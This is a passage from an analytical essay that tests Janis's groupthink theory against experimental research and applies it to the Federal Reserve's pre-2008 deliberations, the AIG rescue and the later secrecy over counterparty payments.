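Qureshi (2026) argues in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the advisers mistook the missiles for part of a Soviet plot against West Berlin, when the Soviet Union was reacting to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, favored a peaceful settlement without a blockade, and the White House smeared him as an appeaser. If the crisis had ended in war, Janis could easily have used these facts as evidence of groupthink.

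A careful process can also end badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied two American military rescue attempts, one for the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and one for the hostages in Iran in 1980. They found far more signs of careful deliberation than of groupthink, yet both operations had embarrassing results.

Still, the quality of the process probably matters. Esser describes a 1987 study by Herek, Janis and Huth of 19 international crises that American presidents faced. The more of the seven mistakes a president's group made, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. This supports the last step of the theory, that a bad process leads to bad results, but it does not show that cohesion caused the bad process.

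### Tests on historical cases

Tetlock and colleagues ran the most thorough historical test in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992). They studied Janis's seven cases and three others he had suggested. Coders read published accounts of each decision and ranked a set of statements by how well each described the group, a method called a Q sort. The researchers then compared each ranking with those that perfect examples of groupthink and careful deliberation would produce.

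The results matched Janis's labels for all seven of his cases. Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fit the groupthink pattern, while the two rescues did not. These results are less independent than they look, because the people who wrote the accounts knew how each case had ended and may have described the groups accordingly.

The researchers also estimated that faulty structure and procedures were strongly linked to a drive for agreement, which in turn was linked to the symptoms and the mistakes. Cohesion and stress had weak links at most.

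McCauley reached a similar result when he reexamined Janis's cases. He concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes his own view, and members with similar backgrounds. Cohesion and external threat were present in every case, including the successes, so they could not predict groupthink. Janis's cases therefore show that a cohesive group under threat can decide well, but they cannot rule out that cohesion is necessary for groupthink.

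McCauley's evidence for the other conditions is thin. Aldag and Fuller checked his six examples of groupthink for six of these conditions, including isolation and a leader who promotes his own view. The conditions were present 21 times and absent 15 times. In the five examples other than Watergate, the cover-up that forced President Richard Nixon to resign, they were present as often as they were absent.

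### What experiments found about cohesion and leaders

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, because researchers can set the conditions before anyone knows how a group will decide. Matie Flowers (1977) gave a school personnel problem to teams of students, some made up of friends and others of strangers. She trained some leaders to invite discussion and others to press for their own solution. Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members were friends made no difference.

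Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little support for the claim about cohesion, and some results contradicted it. In three of the studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. Mullen and colleagues (1994) pooled nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. But their data suggested that cohesion may hurt decisions when a group is large and its members are bound by personal liking rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group.

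Cohesion may also do harm when combined with stress, as Janis thought. Turner and colleagues (1992) told some groups that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they did poorly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions. Threatened groups made better decisions when the researchers had already given them an excuse for failing. But groups with neither cohesion nor a threat also did poorly, which Janis's theory does not explain.

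The findings on leaders are more consistent. Esser reports that groups with directive leaders generally mentioned fewer facts, considered fewer solutions or tended to accept the leader's choice. In one study, however, groups discussed more options when leaders promoted their own preferred option.

Aldag and Fuller agree that directive leadership has the best support, but they consider some of that support almost circular. If a leader pushes one option and discourages discussion of others, the group will discuss fewer options. The experiments also provide more evidence about discussions than about decisions. In a 1994 experiment by Richardson, groups with directive leaders censored themselves more and mentioned fewer facts, but the reported effects did not include worse decisions.

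The claim that isolation from outsiders harms decisions has even less experimental support. Only one of the studies in Esser's review examined it, using questionnaires from student teams in a business simulation. Isolated teams considered fewer options and made poorer decisions, but they also consulted experts more often, which Janis would not have expected. The evidence against isolation therefore comes mostly from historical cases.

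Holding people to account seems to help. In a 1991 experiment by Kroon and colleagues, groups that expected to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks.

All these studies tested only parts of the theory, and those Aldag and Fuller reviewed used students whose decisions had no real consequences. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes a broader experiment by Won-Woo Park in 2000 that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two received significant support, and seven results were significant in the opposite direction. Aldag, one of the theory's harshest critics, acknowledges that Janis meant it for extremely stressful decisions, which role-playing cannot reproduce. But the theory's defenders have no comparable experiment with better results. It is sensible to keep the findings about leaders and procedures, treat isolation as a plausible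 danger, and stop assuming that friendship among decision-makers is harmful in itself.

### Why groups miss what only one member knows

Groups can also make bad decisions without any pressure to agree, because their members tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Suppose three officials must choose between two plans, and every advantage counts equally. Plan A has four advantages, which all three officials know. Plan B has six, but each official knows only two, which the others don't know. Each official therefore sees four reasons for A and two for B, although B is better.

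A discussion should correct this, but it may not. Suppose each official has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. An advantage of A goes unmentioned only if all three fail to bring it up, so its chance of coming up is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, or 66 percent.

Only one person can mention each advantage of B, so each has a 30 percent chance of coming up. On average, each official will hear 1.2 of the four advantages of B that he did not know. He ends the meeting with four reasons for A and about three for B, and still prefers A, even though nobody has kept quiet out of loyalty or fear. In practice the bias may be worse, because people who already prefer A have more reason to bring up facts in its favor.

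Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three fictional candidates, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When every member had all of it, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter did.

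This finding has much stronger support than the theory of groupthink. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, describes an analysis of 72 studies, with 4,795 groups and more than 17,000 people, which found that groups spend most of their time on information their members already share. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, pooled 65 studies that divided information among group members, as Stasser and Titus did. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

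The experiments exaggerate the problem in one way, because the researchers arranged the facts so that each member would start with the wrong preference. But a group drawn from one industry has a related weakness, because its members know many of the same things. An outsider may be the only person who can tell them something they don't know.

### Real dissent and devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is supposed to bring out neglected facts and objections. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this technique with real disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). People who heard someone argue sincerely for a minority view came up with more and better solutions than people who heard someone play devil's advocate. Hearing a devil's advocate also tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

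Groups usually look for information that supports their favorite option. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. They put 201 managers and other employees into groups of three, some with members who all preferred the same option and some with members who disagreed. They also told some groups to use a devil's advocate.

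A second experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), tested the effect of dissent in groups whose members held different information. Each of the 135 three-person groups had to choose the best of four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong choice almost never found the right one. Groups that started out divided did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

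One reason for the difference may be that colleagues easily discount a critic who is only doing a job. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor quoted by Yale Alumni Magazine, warns that a board member appointed to raise governance concerns gets typecast, and the others stop listening. Sincere dissenters can be typecast too. Janis says Johnson greeted Bill Moyers, an aide who doubted the Vietnam War, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Moyers could keep his doubts as long as he did not share them outside the group or challenge its basic assumptions.

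The practical lesson is to choose people who already disagree, and to do so before the group settles on a plan. This is harder than assigning someone to argue the other side, especially when officials have only a weekend to act and are calling the people they know best.

### When trust helps

Trust can make it easier to disagree. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safe taking risks in front of one another were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and teams that did so performed better. This fits the laboratory finding that members of cohesive groups often censor themselves less.

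Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, looked at real crises. They surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large companies about a crisis that each team had faced in the past year. Janis's symptoms split into two sets:

- Pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and explaining away warnings went with poor decision-making (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match). They had no significant link to how well the team said it had handled the crisis.
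- A sense of unanimity, invulnerability and moral rightness went with better reported performance (0.47).

The second result is tentative, because the questions behind it did not measure one consistent trait. Teams that had come through a crisis successfully may also have remembered themselves as more united than they were. Performance was most strongly linked (0.56) to a team's efforts to communicate and exchange resources with people outside it, which a close-knit team can also do.

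The wider research has the same uncertainty about cause and effect. Mullen and Copper pooled earlier studies in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* and found that cohesive groups perform slightly better, but success seems to produce cohesion more than the reverse.

*Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) compared the leadership of seven large companies during a successful period and an unsuccessful one. The successful teams were more like Janis's careful groups overall, but they also tended to be cohesive and to have strong, opinionated leaders. Some of the failing teams argued so much that they split into factions. A forceful leader may narrow a discussion but still help the group make a decision and carry it out.

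Familiarity can even help when members hold different information. Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues (1996), in *Group Composition and Decision Making*, asked groups of three to solve a murder mystery. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but when each member had a clue that the others lacked, groups did better if at least two members already knew each other.

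## Did groupthink mislead officials before and during the crisis?

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, brings together the Federal Reserve Board's governors and the presidents of the twelve regional banks. The Fed publishes full transcripts of the committee's meetings about five years later, so researchers can avoid the problem of hindsight by reading what participants said about housing while prices were still rising. Nobody has published a comparable record of the call on which Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner decided to rescue AIG, so the evidence about the crisis itself consists mostly of e-mails, testimony and later interviews.

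### What the Federal Reserve discussed before the crisis

In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) asked why the committee was so slow to recognize the crisis. For an earlier version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they ran a topic model on the transcripts from 2000 to 2008, using a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each passage belongs to each group. They also read the transcripts closely.

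They found that the usual macroeconomic subjects, such as growth and inflation, dominated the meetings throughout. Members discussed the housing market, subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and the securities that banks made from those mortgages, but never connected these subjects. Even after Lehman failed, members showed surprisingly little awareness that a serious collapse was under way.

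Fligstein and colleagues blame the framework the members shared, which was macroeconomics. Macroeconomists study totals for the whole economy, so officials trained in the subject will ask how much less people will spend if their houses lose value. They are less likely to ask who owns the mortgage bonds, who has insured them, and what happens if all the owners demand cash in the same week. The researchers also found that members tended to interpret worrying facts positively and treat odd ones as normal.

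*What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) counts words in the transcripts from 2003 to 2007. Members usually used inflation-related terms hundreds of times in a meeting but rarely mentioned credit default swaps or CDOs before 2007. In a VoxEU summary, the researchers add that mentions fell again in 2008, when members were too busy managing the crisis to diagnose it.

The committee had also forgotten a useful warning from the 1998 near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily and held huge positions in derivatives. Governor Laurence Meyer told the committee at the time that it should study the episode, and complained that reporters who called him knew more about the fund than he did. After a conference call that followed, members mentioned the fund only twice before 2007, both times in passing.

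Word counts are also subject to hindsight bias, because the researchers chose the words after they knew which ones mattered. A committee that sets interest rates will naturally talk mostly about inflation and growth. But the Fed was also responsible for the stability of the financial system, and its committee spent very little time on it.

### The members who raised alarms

If the committee had suffered from groupthink as Janis described it, one would expect members to keep their doubts to themselves. Several of them did not, as the examples that Golub and colleagues collected show:

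| Meeting | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Joshua Gallin, a staff economist, said that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent. | Richard Peach of the New York Fed said that sound economic reasons could explain the prices. |
| June 2005 | Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, said that his bank supervisors saw parts of Florida as an accident waiting to happen. | He and others seemed to regard the trouble as local. |
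| June 2005 | Governor Susan Bies said that banks were selling risky mortgages on to investors and that lenders were repeating old mistakes. | By the end of the meeting she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits. |
| September 2005 | Bies asked about the new markets in mortgage securities. | Chairman Alan Greenspan suggested a coffee break. |
| December 2006 | Bies said that many mortgage securities were riskier than investors had realized. | Bernanke, by then chairman, summed up that housing and cars were weak but the rest of the economy was doing well. |

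In these exchanges, the other officials let Bies speak and then moved on. At the June 2005 meeting, which opened with five staff reports on housing, the president of the Chicago Fed said he found the information comforting. The president of the St. Louis Fed suggested, "just for the hell of it", that property might be too cheap.

Golub and colleagues think the way the committee ran its meetings made it hard for a warning to gather support. Members spoke in turn, for about five minutes each, and seldom answered one another. At every meeting they had to set an interest rate and agree on a public statement, and they spent a lot of time on the statement's wording. In December 2006, for example, Bernanke weighed at length whether to write that recent indicators "have been mixed".

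The discussion also started from a staff forecast called the Greenbook. Members supported it in more than 60 percent of their references to it. The part with the summary and forecast contained little about finance, which took up 3 of its 51 pages in January 2006. In the main forecasting model, house prices affected the economy mostly by making consumers feel richer or poorer. In September 2007 the Fed's research director, David Stockton, admitted that much of what was happening in financial markets did not directly feed into the staff's models.

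These routines suggest another explanation for what Fligstein and colleagues found. If members speak in turn and don't respond to one another, the subjects they raise will stay separate whatever theory they believe in. Golub and colleagues also found that members rarely cited academic work. At meetings between 1996 and 2007, nobody mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information and which critics often blame for the crisis.

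But economists can share a way of thinking without quoting theory to each other. By the second half of the 2000s, almost two thirds of the Fed's top officials had a doctorate in economics. Fligstein has argued that academic economists increasingly dominated the Fed, according to an article republished by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform. The two studies are fairly consistent if the shared framework reached the committee through the staff's forecasts, which most members accepted and which left out most of the financial system.

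Members also had a considered reason for doing little about house prices. Greenspan and Bernanke both believed that bubbles are hard to identify in time, that bursting one on purpose can do harm, and that a central bank can limit the damage afterwards. This had seemed to work when technology shares crashed in 2001. The belief was a bad guide to 2008, when banks and insurers had borrowed heavily against the overpriced assets, but Fed officials had examined it. At the June 2005 meeting, one staff member presented the case for acting against bubbles alongside the standard policy of leaving them alone, and another used the Fed's model to argue against his concerns.

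### Who was missing from the meetings

The Fed had people who knew more about risky lending, but they worked in its Division of Banking Supervision and Regulation. Between 1996 and 2007 the division's senior staff took part in only four FOMC discussions: one about a hedge fund in 1998, one about housing in 2005, and those at the last two meetings of 2007. In March 2008 the president of the Boston Fed, Eric Rosengren, said it was great to see bank supervisors at the table and suggested inviting them more often.

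The committee did not hear much from bankers either. Golub and colleagues found that the regional banks' reports for four meetings in 2005 and 2006 quoted business contacts in manufacturing, construction and retail about seven times as often as contacts in finance. The interest-rate committee may therefore have heard too little about Wall Street before the AIG rescue, even though officials relied too much on Wall Street's advice during it.

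Bank supervisors knew about the loans and economists knew about the wider economy, but the two groups rarely met. This resembles experiments in which each member of a group knows something the others don't. The committee would have had the same problem however friendly its members were.

Golub and colleagues found no evidence that bankers had corrupted Fed officials, though they acknowledge that public documents would be unlikely to contain it. They think it more plausible that officials had absorbed some of the industry's outlook, which is also hard to prove from a transcript.

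### Why so few members voted no

The voting record looks more like groupthink than the discussions do. From 1957 to 1993, governors dissented from the committee's decisions 204 times and regional presidents 169 times, according to figures in Calomiris (2020). From 1994 to 2013, the presidents dissented 72 times and the governors four times. Calomiris says members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting so that they don't show up in the votes.

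The timing of the fall in public dissent suggests another cause, the Fed's 1993 decision to start publishing its transcripts. *Transparency & Deliberation* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) discusses earlier research which found that members are less likely to dissent from the chair when their words will become public. The paper's own analysis found that publication made members conform more but also prepare better, and that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. Members may therefore have continued to disagree but voiced less dissent in public to protect their reputations.

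Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, studied transcripts from 1966 to 1990 and found that members who dissented had much less ability to affect policy at later meetings. If that was still true in 2005, a governor worried about mortgages also had a practical reason not to vote against the chairman over them. A governor who held back a dissent to keep influence may still have disagreed with the chairman, whereas Janis was describing people who come to believe what their group believes.

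### Two institutions that examined themselves

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's economies and lends to countries in trouble, also failed to give a clear warning. Its Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007 in a 2011 report, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*. The evaluators blamed groupthink, along with intellectual capture, weak analytical methods and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Some senior staff told them that voicing strong contrary views could ruin a career.

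David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied the New York Fed's bank supervisors in 2009 at the bank's own request. He found that they deferred too much to the banks, were afraid to contradict their bosses, and weakened their findings in order to reach agreement. The reporter Jake Bernstein later cited Beim's study when he published transcripts from a former New York Fed examiner, Carmen Segarra, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why doesn't the Fed stop crises?*

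Both reviews found that some people kept quiet, which the FOMC transcripts could not have shown. But Janis thought that people in a close-knit group feel safe from punishment, so fear of a boss is not groupthink in his sense. Deference to banks is closer to cultural capture. Writers on the subject often use "groupthink" more loosely. For example, Baerg and Lowe (2018), who also studied FOMC transcripts, use it for the tendency of people with similar education and jobs to reach similar conclusions.

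That looser meaning fits the IMF best. Its economists did not sit on the Fed's committee and were not bound by its loyalties, yet they made much the same mistake. So did many private investors who bought mortgage bonds with their own money. When separate groups make the same mistake, their shared training and assumptions explain it better than the social ties within any one group.

### Why there was no plan for AIG

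By the weekend of September 13, 2008, officials could see the crisis, and the question was how well they would think during it. SIGTARP's 2009 audit criticized the New York Fed for having no public rescue ready in case private lenders refused to save AIG.

The officials were aware of the danger at AIG. On Sunday, New York Fed staff sent Geithner a memo with six reasons for supporting the company, mostly about the harm its failure would do to its trading partners. At 3:16 a.m. on Tuesday they sent him another, arguing that an AIG bankruptcy could be worse than Lehman's because AIG's derivatives were more complex, its failure would come as a bigger surprise, and markets had already taken one shock. But nobody had worked out the terms of a loan.

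One cause was that officials did not see AIG as their responsibility. The Congressional Oversight Panel quotes an e-mail that Brian Peters, a senior vice president at the New York Fed, sent to colleagues on Monday morning. He wrote that the bank did not supervise AIG and must not present itself as responsible for it, and that AIG had "options (albeit unpleasant)" to solve the problem itself. Geithner later testified that it had seemed inconceivable over the weekend that the Fed could or should prevent AIG's collapse.

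Officials also had a tactical reason not to prepare a public loan, because bankers who learned of one would have had less reason to lend their own money. On Monday afternoon Paulson told reporters that the talks in New York had nothing to do with a government loan. But officials could have had a few lawyers draft loan terms in secret.

Failing to prepare for setbacks is one of the seven mistakes Janis expected from groupthink, but the officials' failure to prepare has simpler explanations. The same few officials were working on Lehman, they doubted that AIG was their job, and they wanted the banks to believe that no public money was coming.

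### Borrowed terms

The New York Fed reused the private lenders' draft for its own loan and told AIG's chief executive that the terms were not negotiable. AIG would pay interest of 8.5 percentage points above a standard bank lending rate, an upfront fee of 2 percent, and 8.5 percent a year on any part of the $85 billion it did not borrow. It had two years to repay.

These terms made sense for private lenders, who wanted a high return and a quick exit, but less sense for a central bank trying to keep AIG from failing. SIGTARP concluded that the high interest rate left AIG's longer-term cash problem unsolved and helped make further aid necessary. In November officials cut the rate, reduced the fee on unborrowed money to 0.75 percent and gave AIG five years to repay.

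We can learn little about how a group's members get along from its decision to adopt the only draft available a few hours before a company runs out of cash. Officials also wanted harsh terms, to limit moral hazard. Their decision was weaker in that they relied on the bankers' view of what a loan to AIG should look like, even though their own goal was different.

### Was it a "binary choice"?

Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told the Congressional Oversight Panel that officials had faced "a binary choice" between letting AIG file for bankruptcy and lending it money. This was nearly true on Tuesday morning, because AIG was about to run out of cash.

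Officials also used the phrase to make a much broader claim. They told the Panel that the only alternative to letting AIG fail was to rescue the whole company and pay all its trading partners in full. The Panel rejected this claim, and listed several things that officials could have done:

- start work on AIG earlier
- ask more banks to join a private rescue, and press them harder
- combine private and public money
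- lend only on condition that AIG negotiate discounts with its trading partners

Geithner answered that a central banker should not press private firms into deals they did not find attractive. That is hard to reconcile with what he and Paulson asked of the big banks over the Lehman weekend. He also testified that paying everyone in full was necessary to stop a panic. This is a better argument, because AIG had borrowed $20 billion from money market funds, about four times as much as Lehman, and Lehman's failure had just started a run on those funds.

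The Panel admits that the options had narrowed sharply by the final hours. Even then, the Fed could have lent enough for a few weeks and made further lending depend on talks with the trading partners. This would have been risky, because lenders might have doubted the government's commitment, but it was an option between failure and an unconditional rescue.

Early on Tuesday, New York Fed staff e-mailed Geithner a further proposal to let AIG's parent company fail while the government reinsured about $38 billion of contracts that protected workers' pension savings. The staff noted that Congress would have to pass a law first. Congress took about two weeks to approve TARP even after Lehman's collapse, so the plan could not have worked by Tuesday evening. The e-mail is still relevant to groupthink because it shows that at least some people at the New York Fed were willing to send their president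 an alternative he had not chosen.

### Bankers and banking regulators

The Panel thought the officials' circle was too narrow, writing that everyone involved in the rescue had the perspective of "either a banker or a banking regulator". This is a little exaggerated, because the Panel's own account places officials from New York's insurance department at the Monday meetings. But JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs largely ran the first of those meetings, according to one person who was there, and people who dealt with banks for a living made the final decision.

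People with that background would naturally worry most about what happens to other banks when a large borrower fails to pay. A bankruptcy lawyer might have started from the idea that creditors usually share the losses. The New York Fed's staff were unsure how healthy AIG's insurance companies were. Officials also told the Panel that, before the Fed approved the loan, they had not discussed with European bank supervisors how an AIG bankruptcy would affect European banks, although some of AIG's largest trading partners were European.

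Officials later changed the reasons they gave in public for rescuing AIG. In September 2008 they did not mention its insurance customers as a specific concern, but by early 2009 they were stressing the danger to households, small businesses and retirement plans. The Panel suspected that they were looking for more sympathetic beneficiaries than banks. Staff memos from September do discuss the insurance companies, so officials did not invent the concern afterwards, but it was not their main reason at the time.

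### How officials received Sheila Bair's objections

Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), was the best-known skeptic among the senior officials. She had no say over AIG, but she clashed with the others over the banks that autumn. In her memoir she complains that they often brought her into decisions late and told her little. Her critics called her a poor team player, which is how Janis would expect a close-knit group to describe a dissenter.

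Objections from Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, changed policy. In her memoir, she says Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner asked her in October 2008 to guarantee the banking system's debts very broadly. She agreed to cover only newly issued debt, and banks had to pay a fee for it. This is her side of the argument, but the FDIC's program did have those limits. The others had to bargain with her because the law required her agency's consent. Susan Bies had no such power over mortgage lending when she raised her doubts at the Fed, and she had to persuade a committee that was busy with something else.

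### Groupthink or a shared outlook?

Time pressure explains much of what happened on Tuesday, September 16, but less of what happened before it, because officials had known for days that AIG was in trouble. Missing information also narrowed their options. The bankers could not work out how much cash AIG needed, and a partial rescue is more dangerous when nobody knows the size of the shortfall. The law mattered most, because the Fed could lend to AIG but could not take it over and make its creditors share the losses. Any group of officials, however independent-minded, would have faced these limits.

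Some of the evidence matches Janis's list of mistakes. Officials considered few options, consulted few outsiders and had no backup plan. But a tired group with two days to act and limited legal authority would make the same mistakes for other reasons. The evidence for symptoms specific to groupthink, such as self-censorship and pressure on doubters, is much weaker. Officials also changed course quickly, letting Lehman fail on Monday and saving AIG on Tuesday, whereas Janis's groups tend to stick to a decision despite bad news.

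A shared professional outlook accounts for more than groupthink does. It explains why economists at the Fed and the IMF overlooked the same risks, and why officials treated AIG mainly as a danger to banks. It also explains why open warnings had so little effect before the crisis, since the people who heard them had no way to fit them into their forecasts. Groupthink may still have played a part on the Tuesday call, but there is no transcript to check.

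Janis's remedies mostly aim to get doubts into the open. They might have helped the examiners Beim interviewed, who had doubts but were afraid to voice them. They would have done little for the FOMC, where Bies voiced her doubts repeatedly. That committee needed people who knew how mortgage securities worked, a forecast that included the financial system, and a rule that somebody had to answer a warning before the meeting moved on. For AIG, officials needed bankruptcy and insurance experts writing alternatives before the weekend began, and a law that allowed officials to use one of those alternatives.

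## What did the rescues cost in public legitimacy?

The officials who managed the 2008 crisis stopped the panic, but most Americans disliked how they did it. In *Democratically accountable adhocracy?*, Wallach (2015) reports that in early 2010, 60 percent of Americans disapproved of the government's aid to banks and 32 percent approved. More people thought that TARP and the carmaker rescue had hurt the economy than thought they had helped. Wallach, who expanded the argument in his book *To the Edge*, adds that trust in government fell to a historic low in this period. Some of the anger was about insiders, but much of it had other causes.

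### Good results and fair procedures

A government needs people to go along with decisions that they dislike. The political scientist Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, explains that they do so when they regard the government as legitimate, and he identifies two sources of that belief:

- **Input legitimacy** comes from government "by the people". Citizens accept a policy because those who made it respond to what voters want.
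- **Output legitimacy** comes from government "for the people". Citizens accept a policy because it solves a problem they share.

Scharpf thinks neither can fully replace the other. He also argues that a policy needs stronger justification the more it hurts interests people care about. By that standard, rescuing unpopular firms with public money in a recession needed very strong justification.

Schmidt, another political scientist, adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process officials use to turn demands into policy. The psychologist Tom Tyler similarly found, in surveys about the police and the courts, that people more readily accept a decision that goes against them if they think the procedure was fair. Most complaints about the insider network of 2008 concern the process, so a good result could only partly answer them.

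Whether a rescue was legal is a separate matter from whether the public accepted it. In September 2008 the Treasury stopped a run on money market funds by guaranteeing them with the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had set up in 1934 for dealing in foreign currencies. The legal argument was that a collapse of the American economy would affect the dollar. In the Law & Liberty essay *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Wallach calls this probably the most legally ridiculous action of the year, yet it worked and hardly anyone complained. The bonuses that AIG paid in March 2009 were lawful, but they caused the greatest public fury of the crisis.

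### How the New York Fed kept the AIG payments from view

The most detailed account of the secrecy around AIG is the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Public Disclosure As A Last Resort* (2010). Staff wrote it for the committee's Republican minority, led by Darrell Issa, two days before a hearing on Geithner's role. Geithner was by then Treasury Secretary under a Democratic president, and the staff also wanted to stop a Democratic bill that would have given the Federal Reserve new powers. Some of their conclusions now look wrong. They called it "ludicrous" to think that taxpayers would profit from the payments to AIG's trading partners, but the Federal Reserve later made money on its AIG loans. The report is still valuable because it quotes e-mails from the files of the New York Fed and AIG.

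On November 11, 2008, the day after officials announced Maiden Lane III, Alejandro Latorre, an assistant vice president at the New York Fed, deleted a sentence from a document for prospective contractors. The sentence showed that the banks would get par, and he told colleagues that they did not want to disclose this "unless absolutely necessary". The same day, the finance chief of AIG's swaps subsidiary urged colleagues to explain the price because people were confused about it. AIG's head of communications agreed but said the Fed was "very sensitive" and would have to approve any explanation.

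In September, AIG had promised to show its securities filings to the New York Fed's lawyers, Davis Polk, before publishing them. Davis Polk crossed out a sentence in AIG's draft filing for December 24 that said the banks had received 100 percent of par for the latest batch of securities.

In *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties*, Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, told the House committee that the sentence was slightly wrong. The banks had received $6.7 billion in cash and kept $9.2 billion in collateral, a total of $15.9 billion against a par value of $16 billion. The filing included the cash, collateral and par figures, so anyone could make the comparison. Baxter also noted that the Wall Street Journal had reported the par price on November 12 and stock analysts had written about it in early December.

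This shows that the New York Fed did not hide the price from investors, but it is less convincing about motive. The difference was well under 1 percent, so adding "nearly" would have made the sentence accurate, and Latorre's e-mail does not mention accuracy. An ordinary reader would also have understood the sentence much more easily than the three figures.

The names of the banks were more closely guarded. They appeared in an attachment called Schedule A, which also listed each security and its price. AIG left the attachment out of both December filings. On December 30 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told AIG either to publish it or to submit it with a request for confidentiality.

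James Bergin, a lawyer at the New York Fed, asked whether SEC staff could read the list at the Fed instead, so that the SEC would not hold a copy that the public could request. The SEC refused, but agreed to keep the list in an area reserved for national security files. In one e-mail Bergin wrote that the SEC's rules gave the New York Fed "some pause" because AIG would have to consent to the SEC sharing the list with Congress.

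Senators criticized the secrecy on March 5, 2009, at a hearing with Donald Kohn, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman. The next day, Latorre wondered whether there was a way to get Congress off its "fixation" on the names, but Bergin warned colleagues that too many people knew the names to keep them from a determined Congress.

AIG published the banks' names on March 16, with the total each had received. Its lawyers had drafted a letter offering to release the whole schedule, but AIG never sent it. In May the SEC agreed to keep the details of each security confidential until November 2018.

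### Was there a good reason for the secrecy?

Federal Reserve officials had warned that naming the banks could destabilize AIG and the markets and harm the banks' business. After the names were released, Barofsky told Congress that "the sky did not fall" and that he had found no sign of any such harm. According to the House staff, Baxter admitted in an interview that the arguments for withholding the names had proved unfounded.

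Baxter defended the original decision in his testimony, saying that AIG had feared in December that customers would leave if they thought the government would expose them, and that this could have led to another downgrade. By March AIG had decided to close its derivatives business, so it had less to lose. These arguments are reasonable, and the calm after the release does not prove that an earlier release would have been safe. But March was also a risky month, since American share prices hit their lowest point of the crisis a week before AIG published the names.

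Baxter had a stronger case for hiding the details of each security. Maiden Lane III still had to sell the securities, and buyers who knew what it had paid could have bargained for lower prices. But hiding the prices also kept the public from seeing which banks gained the most from payment at par.

In one case market stability does not seem to have been the concern. On November 17, 2008, AIG was about to disclose a bonus package worth millions of dollars for its chief financial officer. A Davis Polk partner e-mailed Baxter that the timing was very bad, because Paulson and Bernanke were about to appear before Congress, and asked whether there was any chance of getting the package "unagreed to". AIG never made the filing. The House staff believed that the New York Fed had pressed AIG to drop the package. In his testimony, Baxter answered four other allegations about AIG's disclosures but not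 this one.

Geithner said he had no part in the decision to withhold the payment details, and Baxter supported him. The e-mails show that Geithner reviewed other statements about AIG, but none of the e-mails that the House staff quoted shows him ordering anyone to hide the banks' names.

Objections came from both parties. The committee's Democratic chairman, Towns (2010), said in *The Federal Bailout of A.I.G* that the payments had created "an air of suspicion and distrust", starting with the refusal to name the banks. The refusal also hurt the officials' defense against the charge of favoritism, because for four months they withheld some of their best evidence, which was that most of the money had gone to foreign banks.

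### What the polls measured

Suspicion of insider dealing was widespread before AIG published the names. Economists at the University of Chicago and Northwestern University began surveying Americans' trust in the financial system in late 2008 and asked what had motivated Paulson when he designed the government's response. Global Custodian's *Only 22 Percent Of Americans Trust Current Financial System* reports that 40 percent thought he had acted in the country's interest, 40 percent thought he had meant to benefit Goldman Sachs, and 20 percent had no opinion. (City Journal's *Anti Trust America* puts the Goldman figure at 50 percent, which excludes people with no opinion.) Investigators have never found evidence that Paulson acted for Goldman, so the loss of trust went well beyond what anyone had proved.

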